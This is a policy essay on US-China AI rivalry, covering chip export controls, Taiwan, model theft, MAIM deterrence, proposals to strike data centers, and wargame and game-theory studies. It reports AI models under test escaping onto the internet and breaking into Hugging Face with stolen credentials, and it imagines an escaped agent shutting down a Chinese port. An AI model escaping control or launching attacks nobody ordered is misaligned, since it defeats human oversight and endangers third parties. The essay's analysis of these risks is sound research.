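In December 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to China. By May 2026, it had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times. But the Chinese government restricted purchases of the H200, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping it to China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

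Huang told Congress in December 2026 that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing will do this anyway, because it knows Washington could cut off the chips at any time. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 supports that argument, since Chinese leaders seem to regard dependence on American chips as a danger even when Washington is willing to sell.

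The truce survived a smaller clash in June 2026. After the Pentagon designated several leading Chinese companies, China put 10 American companies on its export control list and restricted 46 from government contracts, according to Seth in *Fragile truce tested as tit-for-tat moves return*. The 10 included MP Materials, which owns a major American rare earth mine. Beijing targeted particular companies instead of stopping the trade as a whole.

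On November 16, Washington restricted the foreign data centers from which Chinese companies rent chips. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 760 H100s provide (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Most advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the aim was to keep companies from using remote access to get around existing controls.

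China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were already preparing for a response. But a week later, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban to January 27, 2027.

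China showed this restraint partly because its experts did not treat the rule as Trump's settled policy. In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, says that American agencies have "different practices" and that China is being patient while Washington decides what it wants. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the scholar Chen Hong attributes the rule to domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. Trump lent this view some support by helping Huang, who had resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, get his job back. Xi also wants calm before a party congress in 2027. The scholar Zhao Minghao told Hindustan Times that Beijing still has a "re-escalation switch".

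The restraint may not last once the rule starts to take effect. Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that rented chips could supply a third of Chinese technology companies' AI computing power in 2027. Foreign data centers have 90 days, until about mid-February, to get licenses. The wider trade truce expires on January 10 and the minerals suspension on January 27, so three deadlines fall within six weeks. Washington also announced plans in late November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. As with the cutoff of oil to Japan in 1941, how officials enforce the rule may matter more than its wording.

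### Whether chips make war over Taiwan less likely

China claims Taiwan, whose factories make most of the chips in American data centers. Many people in Taiwan believe these factories protect the island, an idea known as the silicon shield. An invasion would probably wreck them, which would hurt China's economy and give other countries a strong reason to help Taiwan. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that Taiwan and the United States each make half of the chips for the American market. Taiwan's president refused because of the risk to the shield, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

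If dependence on Taiwan's chips restrains China from going to war, cutting China off from AI chips could weaken that restraint. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, warns that the controls may reduce China's dependence on Taiwan while leaving America as dependent as before. Chinese leaders might then expect a war to hurt the United States more than China. But Taiwan also makes large numbers of older chips for cars and other products, and American controls don't restrict most of that trade, so some of the restraint would remain.

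Others think chips have little to do with whether Beijing attacks Taiwan. The Communist government has claimed the island since 1949, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows force if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible, and does not mention industry. An invasion fleet would have to cross a strait about 80 miles wide at its narrowest, perhaps against American submarines and aircraft. On this view, Beijing will attack if it thinks it is about to lose Taiwan for good, or if it becomes confident of winning.

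The timing of China's military exercises favors the political explanation. China held very large exercises in August 2022, right after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan and two months before the first American chip controls. It held more in May 2024, three days after Taiwan's President Lai Ching-te took office. This is only modest evidence, because a government can use exercises to protest a visit without being closer to an invasion.

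Better evidence would come from a period in which China's dependence on Taiwanese chips changed while Taiwan's politics and the military balance did not. If dependence restrains Beijing, military pressure on Taiwan should increase as Chinese-made chips replace Taiwanese ones. If politics and military odds determine Beijing's behavior, the pressure should change with Taiwan's elections and the number of landing ships China has, regardless of where China gets its chips. The rule of November 2026 could provide such a test once it begins to reduce China's computing power. Records of what Chinese leaders tell one another would be better still, but outsiders do not have them.

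### What losing Taiwan's factories would do to each side's compute

Losing the factories would cut off most of both countries' supply of new AI chips, but existing chips would keep running. The United States would lose far more new computing power because it receives most of the world's supply. China would lose most of the Nvidia chips it imports, smuggles or rents, but it could still make Huawei's chips on the mainland.

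China would nevertheless need a long time to catch up. The Institute for Progress puts China's compute in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and America has roughly seven times as much, or about 32 million. If America got no new chips and Huawei kept making 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, China would catch up in about 31 years. If Huawei doubled its output every year, China would catch up early in the fifth year.

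Both figures are rough. America could get some chips from TSMC's factories in Arizona and from Samsung and Intel, while a war would probably cut Huawei off from foreign memory and machine parts. Old chips would also wear out on both sides.

Destroying the factories would therefore be a poor way for China to overtake the United States soon, but it could keep the United States from pulling much further ahead. As Triolo warns, a government that feared a permanent American lead might consider that reason enough to move against Taiwan. None of the three arguments about the silicon shield accounts for this motive, which would grow stronger as the American lead grew.

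### Theft of models and covert cyber operations

A government that fears falling behind can also try to steal its rival's models. Theft narrows the gap without destroying anything, and governments usually treat it as espionage and respond with indictments, sanctions or spying of their own. It may make the thief less likely to attack, because a country with a copy of the best model has less reason to fear falling behind. But the victim learns that its lead is shorter than it thought.

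The greater danger is that the victim will mistake theft for sabotage. An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to damage it, and a company that discovers the intruder cannot easily tell which was intended. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called a broader version of this problem the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book. A state may break into foreign networks only to learn about threats, but the owner of the network has to assume an attack could follow.

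American officials already have to judge the intent behind Chinese hacking of targets outside the AI industry. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon has kept access to American communications, energy, transportation and water systems, apparently to prepare for disrupting them in a crisis. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which members of Congress played the American side in a crisis over Taiwan and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then turned to corrupting the data used to schedule cargo. CSIS points out that even a short disruption would leave American leaders unsure whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or beginning an attack.

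This ambiguity can also keep a conflict small. A government that isn't sure who attacked it, or doesn't have to admit publicly that it was attacked, is under less pressure to retaliate. This advantage disappears in a crisis if leaders think they could lose the war by waiting for certainty.

### Whether an AI agent could be mistaken for a state

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The models found a way onto the internet and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get in. CSIS treats the incident as a sign of a new age in cyber strategy, but it does not report that anyone blamed a foreign government. The incident shows that AI agents can carry out a serious attack that nobody ordered, but it does not show that a government would mistake such an attack for an act of war.

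Such a mistake is still plausible if the target is a foreign government or its infrastructure. For example, an American company's agent might break into a Chinese ministry in the same way. Skilled state hackers often exploit unknown software flaws too, and the trail would lead to a company that works with the US government. Washington would deny responsibility whether or not it had ordered the attack. The more often AI agents escape, the more believable such denials become, including false ones.

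Records of the agent's instructions and actions would be the best evidence of an accident. The company would have to find them quickly, and both the company and Washington might hesitate to hand over details of a secret model. Washington could pass on a warning through the planned AI incident channel, but Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it.

In ordinary times, a mistaken accusation of hacking would probably lead to protests and sanctions, because governments have put up with many serious hacks without using force. The same mistake would be much more dangerous during a standoff over Taiwan, when both militaries would expect a war to open with cyberattacks.

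### A hypothetical sequence from a chip rule to a naval standoff

The following sequence is invented and is not a forecast. If each of its six steps had a 50% chance of happening after the previous one, the whole sequence would occur less than 2% of the time. Italics mark the choices that would stop it.

1. In February 2027, the Commerce Department refuses licenses to most of the foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. American officials think they are enforcing an existing rule, while Beijing thinks Trump has broken his word to Xi. *It stops here if* Washington phases in the refusals and tells Beijing in advance how far they will go.
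2. China brings back its minerals ban and stops selling rare earths to American companies, expecting a quick bargain like the one in 2025. The Pentagon fears that it will run short of parts for missiles and treats the move as a threat to national defense. *It stops here if* Beijing names a concession that would restart the sales and Washington agrees to it.
3. Washington bans the sale of spare parts to Chinese chip factories. Chinese leaders now expect their compute to stagnate while America's keeps growing, so they have a reason to act soon. *It stops here if* the two leaders meet and suspend their latest measures, as they did in Busan.
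4. Chinese hackers break into an American AI company to copy its newest model. The company finds them in the system that controls its training runs and reports an attempt at sabotage. The escalation is inadvertent, because the hackers came only to steal. *It stops here if* Washington asks Beijing about the intrusion before retaliating.
5. An AI agent that another American company is testing escapes and shuts down a Chinese port. Nobody ordered this, but Beijing takes it for Washington's revenge. *It stops here if* the company finds the cause within days and Washington shares the records.
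6. China's coast guard begins inspecting ships bound for Taiwan. Beijing means to put pressure on Washington, which sees the start of a blockade and sends warships to escort the merchant vessels. *It stops here if* Beijing sets an early end date for the inspections or Washington holds its warships back while the leaders talk. If neither does, armed ships from both countries will meet in the same waters, and each captain will have to judge whether the other is about to fire.

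## Would a state attack a rival's AI data centers?

No government ordered an attack on an AI data center in that sequence. The best-known theory of AI deterrence holds that governments would order one, or at least threaten to, if a rival tried to build superintelligence alone. Its supporters hope the threat would prevent a race. Critics doubt that any government would carry out the threat against a nuclear power, or fear the consequences if one did.

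### The MAIM argument

The theory comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, rivals respond to any bid for sole AI dominance with sabotage. The argument goes like this:

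1. A state that had superintelligence to itself might be able to dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, every country could suffer.
2. Rivals would see both outcomes as threats to their survival and would not wait for either.
3. AI projects are easy to damage, because they depend on large data centers that need a great deal of power. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing.
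4. Each state expects this response, so none of them makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and his coauthors think this already describes the position of the great powers. They prefer it to three other strategies: putting no limits on AI, relying on every great power to halt voluntarily at some danger threshold, and concentrating development in a single government-led project. (Michael Mazarr of RAND has proposed another alternative, which a later section covers.)

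A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, and never has to carry out the threat if the other side believes it. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens a preventive attack, which has to come before the rival finishes its project and do enough damage to stop it.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the forecast that great powers will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He breaks the forecast into three premises and gives his own confidence in each:

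| Premise | Delaney's confidence |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China sabotages the American effort | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, took the arguments on each side from the original paper, its critics, and a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, and added some of his own. He assumes the United States is ahead, but notes that the roles could be reversed. Russia may have even more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has little hope of competing with them.

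### Whether China would expect to be disempowered

Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party has fallen or that China is no longer a great power. The United States would need a large lead in capability to do that to China, and building superintelligence a week earlier would not be enough. A large lead could open if AI began to improve itself. China would also have reason to fear that an American project could lose control of its AI.

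Fearon objects that AGI will not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a single strike or build a perfect defense, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The attacker could never test such a complicated plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off outside networks, and add other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade such a rival. Delaney similarly argues that if an early superintelligence disabled most of a country's arsenal, dozens of warheads might still be left.

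This is a strong argument against a disarming strike, but it is weaker as a forecast of what a system far more capable than people might eventually invent, since nobody can list its options in advance. It also leaves out some ways China's leaders could lose power. Fearon himself expects AI to make mass subversion easier, and the Communist Party might worry more about losing control at home than about an invasion. Chinese missiles also might not deter a superintelligence that had escaped American control.

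The beliefs of China's leaders may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

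China would also have to see the danger in time. Delaney expects it to follow American projects closely, partly because American companies probably can't keep Chinese spies out. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they could know a lot about these projects and still not see the danger. China might also notice too late if AI improved very suddenly, while slow progress would let it keep up and leave it with less to fear. The pressure to attack is greatest when the change takes months or a few years.

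Delaney's 70% figure assumes that Chinese leaders would give advanced AI much more attention than they do now. That shift is more plausible if the United States makes dramatic progress.

### Whether China would attack

Delaney counts the second premise as true only if sabotage delays American AI by at least six months. That is almost as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models, so China could nearly catch up if it kept up its usual pace. He considers actions ranging from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage to missile strikes and nuclear weapons, and he thinks each step up in severity is much less likely than the one before.

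China's main reason to attack is that it could not rely on an American promise to respect its independence, which is known as a commitment problem. Delaney considers whether American developers could make the promise harder to break by building models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to build a model without this limit. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint on itself.

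The United States might also choose not to use its advantage. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a state get its way while losing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might still lose cities or valuable trade if it tried to overthrow China's government. This gives China a reason to be less afraid, but its leaders would be relying on American self-interest for their survival.

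China also has alternatives to an attack. It could rely on copying the best American models, as it partly does now, to avoid falling so far behind that it is at America's mercy. But running a stolen model takes chips. If both countries had the same model, the one with far more compute could run many more copies of it and improve it faster.

The most familiar objection to MAIM is that nobody knows what would justify an attack. A nuclear explosion is a single, unmistakable event, but the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and his coauthors are especially worried about AI systems that do AI research without people, but Delaney points out that even these systems could arrive gradually.

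Defenders of MAIM reply that ambiguity can deter. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian jet must do before a member shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Defenders also argue that China could show where its limits are by starting with mild attacks and escalating only if the United States continued, which would leave time for talks before either country used missiles.

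The comparison with Russian jets supports MAIM less than it seems to. NATO can see a jet cross a border and respond within minutes, while China would have to judge from stolen reports whether a training run was dangerous. It is also hard for a campaign of sabotage to be both deniable and effective as a warning, because a mild attack conveys a message only if the victim knows who carried it out and why. If a cyberattack looks like a technical fault, the attacker avoids retaliation but sends no warning. Admitting to the attack makes the warning clear but puts the victim under more pressure to respond.

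Attacking civilian projects with missiles would also break with the way great powers treat each other. Delaney answers that strategic ideas can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. But that change followed two atomic bombings and years of study, and China's leaders might have only months to rethink their strategy.

### How much delay an attack could buy

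AI compute is fairly concentrated today, which makes it vulnerable. But by the estimates given earlier, even Colossus 2, the largest single site, has only around 4% of American AI compute. Destroying it would hurt the company that used it far more than it would hurt the country. China would have to attack many sites to stop every leading American developer.

The United States could also replace lost chips much faster than China. At the production rates Epoch AI expects for 2026, Nvidia would make a million H100-equivalents in about sixteen days, while Huawei would take almost fourteen months. Replacing buildings would take longer than replacing chips, but companies could put new chips in sites already under construction or move work to other data centers. The US government could ask less important users to give up their chips.

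As long as Taiwan's factories kept running, the same damage would therefore delay China for much longer than the United States. This is a problem for MAIM, because China would have the stronger reason to attack if it were falling behind. The United States would have a better chance of causing a long delay, but little reason to try while it remained ahead.

Developers could make sabotage even less effective by spreading a training run over several sites or moving chips into protected underground buildings. Delaney replies that this would take so much time, effort and money that China might catch up. He adds that China would not have to destroy the chips if it could make Americans doubt their own models. Even a false claim to have tampered with a model might keep the US military from using it for anything important.

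An attack on a data center works best before the rival finishes training a model, because the rival can copy a finished model to other sites. But the attacker has less evidence at that stage, and it may be hard to show that the model would have been dangerous. Israel faced a similar choice with Iraq's Osirak reactor, which it bombed before the reactor started up.

### Whether the United States would back down

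Delaney thinks the United States would probably negotiate if sabotage were hurting its AI projects. Most Americans do not prioritize world domination and would prefer to avoid a nuclear war, so a settlement in which both countries survived and remained powerful would meet most American goals. China could make such a settlement easier to accept by slowing its own AI development too, which it should be willing to do if it feared superintelligence enough to risk an attack.

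American leaders might not see it this way. Even if they would accept a joint slowdown in peacetime, they might refuse one after an attack because it would look like surrender. They might also think China was bluffing, since Beijing has often issued "final warnings" and then done little. Delaney suggests that Washington could avoid appearing to surrender by saying it slowed down because of its own safety worries. This would be much easier after a secret cyberattack than after missiles had killed people in Tennessee.

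The prospect of American retaliation also affects whether China would attack. If China expected Washington to respond with force, it would have to be much more afraid of American AI to take the risk. The United States might strengthen this expectation by threatening severe retaliation. But as Mueller points out, threats of punishment work poorly against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

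Delaney multiplies his three estimates and gets about a 25% chance that the MAIM forecast comes true. His estimates also imply a 17% chance that China delays the American effort by six months or more and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Refusal would not always mean war, because Washington might repair the damage and carry on. The percentages are one analyst's judgment, and if each estimate were ten percentage points lower, the chance that MAIM works would fall from 25% to 15%.

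The forecast also leaves open whether governments should want MAIM. Delaney compares a nuclear war started by sabotage, a peaceful joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without interference. People who think researchers need many more years to make superintelligence safe may accept some risk of war in return for a slowdown, but those who think the technical problem is manageable, or that nuclear war is the greater danger, will not.

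Supporters and opponents of MAIM would also give American companies opposite advice on security. Supporters might advise leaving projects partly open to foreign spies and hackers, so that rivals would have less reason to bomb them, while opponents would advise securing them as tightly as possible. This openness would also make it easier for China to steal the companies' models.

### The belief that makes both racing and attacking attractive

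Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence is powerful enough to give the United States a decisive advantage, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States gets it. A system that powerful could also escape its developers' control, or give whoever controlled it enough power to undermine democracy at home.

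Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if confident that the other would too. They conclude that the two countries can cooperate if each can check what the other is doing. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to produce the same restraint.

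Their argument is strongest against people who want a race because they expect it to end in American dominance. It is weaker against people who expect AI to bring only economic gains or a better army, since they could favor racing without expecting to threaten China's survival. Chinese leaders, however, might not believe that American aims were that limited.

Fearon rejects the assumption, shared by MAIM and *The Manhattan Trap*, that winning the AI race would let a country overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent. If China's missiles could still deter an American invasion, winning the race would not let the United States conquer China, and China would have much less reason to attack American data centers. American missiles would also discourage such an attack. MAIM requires China to believe that American AI will soon defeat China's nuclear deterrent, and then to attack while the American deterrent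 still works.

The RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash treat this assumption as one of several beliefs that could vary between leaders. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), they argue that the risk of an attack depends on how much harm leaders expect if a rival gets advanced AI, whether they think force would prevent this, and how much they expect to lose by attacking. An attack is most likely when leaders expect terrible consequences from the rival's success and think they can stop it without losing much. Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive attack unlikely overall, but not so unlikely that governments can ignore it.

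Their framework explains why people who disagree about MAIM often seem to be discussing different situations. Hendrycks and his coauthors emphasize the harm from a rival's success and the ease of sabotage. Fearon questions the harm, and other critics question whether sabotage would work. An attack becomes likely only if leaders reject all of these doubts, and they could reject one without rejecting the others.

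### Illustration: how belief changes the acceptable risk of war

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A strike appeals to a government if **q·b·V > e·W**, where:

- q is the chance that the strike works.
- b is how likely the government thinks it is that the rival's lead would be decisive.
- V is what the government would lose if the lead were decisive.
- e is the chance that the strike starts a major war.
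- W is what the government would lose in that war.

The left side is the loss the government expects to avoid by striking, and the right side is the loss it expects from war. Suppose q is 0.3 and a decisive lead would be as bad as a major war, so V = W. The government then prefers to strike if the risk of war is below q × b. It should accept a risk of up to 6% if it thinks there is a 20% chance that the lead would be decisive, and up to 27% if it thinks the chance is 90%, even though the rival's data centers and both countries' weapons are the same in both cases.

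Suppose that a missile strike has a 20% chance of starting a war. It would appeal to the second government but not to the first. A cyberattack that was half as likely to work but had only a 2% chance of starting a war would appeal to both:

| Option | Chance it works | Risk of war | Acceptable risk if b = 0.2 | Acceptable risk if b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | 30% | 20% | 6% | 27% |
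| Cyberattack | 15% | 2% | 3% | 13.5% |

Even the more frightened government would expect to gain more from the cyberattack (11.5% of V) than from the missile strike (7%). A government might therefore use missiles only if it thought a cyberattack could not work, or if it had already tried one and failed.

Having to repeat an attack also raises the risk of war. If the government needed four strikes to have a 30% chance of success, and each had a 10% chance of starting a war, the total risk of war would be about 34%. That is more than even the second government should accept. The illustration leaves out other costs, such as sanctions and lost trade, which would make striking less attractive, and any chance that waiting would lead to war anyway, which would make it more attractive.

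### Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline, though it gives no details. The strikes settle one question about MAIM by showing that a state can hit a large commercial data center and is sometimes willing to. Data centers are big buildings that cannot move, and a country much weaker than China damaged several.

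Iran's strikes on data centers are much weaker evidence about what China or the United States would do. Iran was already under attack, so it did not have to decide whether hitting a data center was worth starting a war. The data centers were in nearby countries, not in the United States. Iran was retaliating against an enemy rather than trying to stop a training run, and nobody has shown that the strikes delayed any leading AI model.

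A Chinese attack on the American mainland would be far more dangerous. The Chinese missiles that can reach it are built mainly to carry nuclear warheads, so American officials would have minutes to decide whether they faced a conventional attack on a few buildings or the start of a nuclear war. Beijing might see an American attack deep inside China as the first step in a campaign against its government or nuclear forces. Neither country has bombed the other's home territory, and Iran's strikes cannot show how either would react.

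### The CNAS study and the Chinese response

American analysts have begun to consider the reverse of Delaney's scenario, in which China is ahead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, examines how Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power as AGI approaches. Its author, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, notes that China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough" and reach AGI first, or come close to it.

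Stokes calls on the US government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from reaching AGI first. The study recommends an exercise to work out when and how the United States should intervene. At an online event in early September, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He includes strikes before China has AGI among the options but does not recommend any strikes now, so TechRadar's headline is misleading.

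Stokes also thinks some options are more likely than others to lead to war. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that cyberattacks on AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar quotes his view that missile and bomb attacks would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He says the agencies choosing targets and weapons would have to consider the danger of a general war.

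Stokes's claim about cyberattacks fits how governments have responded to most hacking so far. It is less certain to hold for an attack on a project that China's leaders thought would decide their country's future. Espionage would probably be less risky, and the United States has enough chips to make good use of a stolen model. But Stokes thinks that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to steal technological secrets.

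The American arms analyst William Hartung called strikes based on how China might later use its data centers "the height of recklessness". This is a good argument against carrying out such strikes, but it is less clearly an argument against studying them. In 1963 and 1964, Robert Johnson's studies of an attack on China's nuclear program gave American officials reasons not to launch one. A similar study of AI could show that a strike would gain little time, or that the evidence needed to justify it would be almost impossible to get. But the study could also make a strike seem more normal, and a public call for one gives China a new reason for fear.

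China's state-run Global Times responded that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed the think tank's ties to the US government and warned that no country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids would be safe if others could call them strategic threats. It acknowledged that Stokes had warned of escalation. It wrote that "China will not let this fantasy succeed" but did not say how China would respond to an attack. Guancha argued that the study cited a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian sites, and that this would push technological competition toward war.

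Global Times also read too much into Stokes's remarks. At the event, he compared AGI to nuclear weapons and said that officials had once learned the science and then "work[ed] backwards" to its policy implications. The newspaper quoted the end of this remark as an admission that his study had aimed to influence policy from the start. It also said the study raised the idea of a "preemptive strike", although a strike to keep China from developing AGI would be preventive. Chinese readers could conclude that Washington was closer to an attack than the study suggests.

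## What crisis exercises and game models show

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project, so researchers have studied such decisions through role-playing exercises and mathematical models. In RAND's exercises, participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action. In the models, too, the choice depends heavily on what a country expects to gain by being first.

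### RAND's exercises for American policymakers

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and presents a crisis. The participants discuss what it means for the United States, consider options from their staffs, and recommend one to the president.

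Rich Girven of RAND says the sessions are two-hour exercises for policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Around October 2025, when RAND published its first report on the series, he counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. That works out to about 13 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

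*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a scenario in which participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for direct support.

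Participants often proposed investing in American AI companies and relaxing energy regulations. They also discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about how to deal with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

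Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, though not necessarily a military attack. That response would have required skipping the government's usual procedures. The belief also affected how seriously participants considered steps that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the risk of attack depends on what leaders believe about a rival's success.

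However, the exercise cannot show that the belief caused the aggressive advice, because participants already held their beliefs when it began. Someone who already distrusted China might both expect AGI to be decisive and favor tough measures, without the first opinion causing the second.

Two Moonshots is more informative about what officials would need to know. Participants had to judge whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company's claim was true. Because they defined AGI differently, they disagreed about how much time the government had to respond. They wanted Washington to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give a rival a durable advantage. American officials had twenty months in 1963 and 1964 to study a similar question about China's bomb.

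Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise (2026), begins with a sudden Chinese lead in AI-enabled cyber operations and the United States already in a window of vulnerability. In Two Moonshots, China's AGI program is only a plan at the start, so Washington could respond by speeding up its own work.

### The Intelligence Rising games

RAND's players all take the American side. In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers who mostly worked at Oxford and Cambridge, players also act for China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had up to 60.

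Four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies, try to reach what the game calls radically transformative AI, the most advanced level in its rules. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, ranging from a treaty to an invasion, and decides how to divide its AI research. The teams commit to their choices at the same time and can keep some secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, guided by scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

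In these games, races often ended with an American bloc facing a Chinese one, and the losing side using military action to keep the winner from deploying its AI. This is preventive attack in the sense used earlier. Gruetzemacher and his coauthors also describe several other patterns:

- Teams often reached the most advanced level at the same time, so no single winner emerged.
- Stealing models or research secrets was one of the most common actions.
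- Players sometimes used force before the end of the game, mostly over Taiwan. But events in Taiwan did not usually decide the outcome, and losing chip supplies slowed AI without stopping it.
- Players found it hard to trust agreements to slow down, and deception was common.

In the exercises, good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals. The facilitators came to think an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and nondemocratic governments was critical. Such a guarantee would address the losing side's main reason to attack, but it would be subject to the commitment problem.

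The finding that losers often attacked is weaker than it sounds. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who had filled out a standard report for only 17 of the 43 games and don't say in how many games losers attacked. The facilitators had also helped design the game, and they decided whether each player's plan succeeded. A facilitator who expects races to end in war may unintentionally make war more likely in the game. The facilitators acknowledge these biases. They also say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI, although their own rules partly caused the outcomes they saw.

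The game format could also encourage attacks. Players have formal conditions for winning, and the game ends after a few hours, so they don't have to face the consequences of an attack. Real leaders in 1950 and 1964 thought a good deal about what would follow an attack, and this was one of the main reasons they held back.

### RAND's model of whether to accelerate

A mathematical model avoids the problem of a biased facilitator by stating all its rules in advance. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. A country can develop AI at a baseline pace, or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. One of the two is certain to reach AGI first. The model has four quantities:

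- A is what the first country to reach AGI gains.
- B is what the second country gains, for example by using AGI after the first has developed it.
- x is the chance that a country gets there first if it holds back while its rival accelerates. It is always below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the harm that both countries suffer if either one accelerates. It could come from AI that escapes control, new weapons of mass destruction or a conflict between great powers.

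RAND doesn't assign numbers to these variables. As an illustration, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. If the United States accelerates alone, it has a 75% chance of gaining 100 and a 25% chance of gaining 20, for an average of 80, or 70 after subtracting a shared cost of 10. The table gives the average US payoff in each case. China's payoffs are the mirror image.

| What the countries do | US payoff if c = 10 | US payoff if c = 30 |
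|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| US accelerates, China holds back | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| US holds back, China accelerates | 30 | 10 |

When the shared cost is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by accelerating whatever China does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if China holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if China accelerates. China has the same incentives, so both accelerate and each gets 50, although each would have gotten 60 if both had held back.

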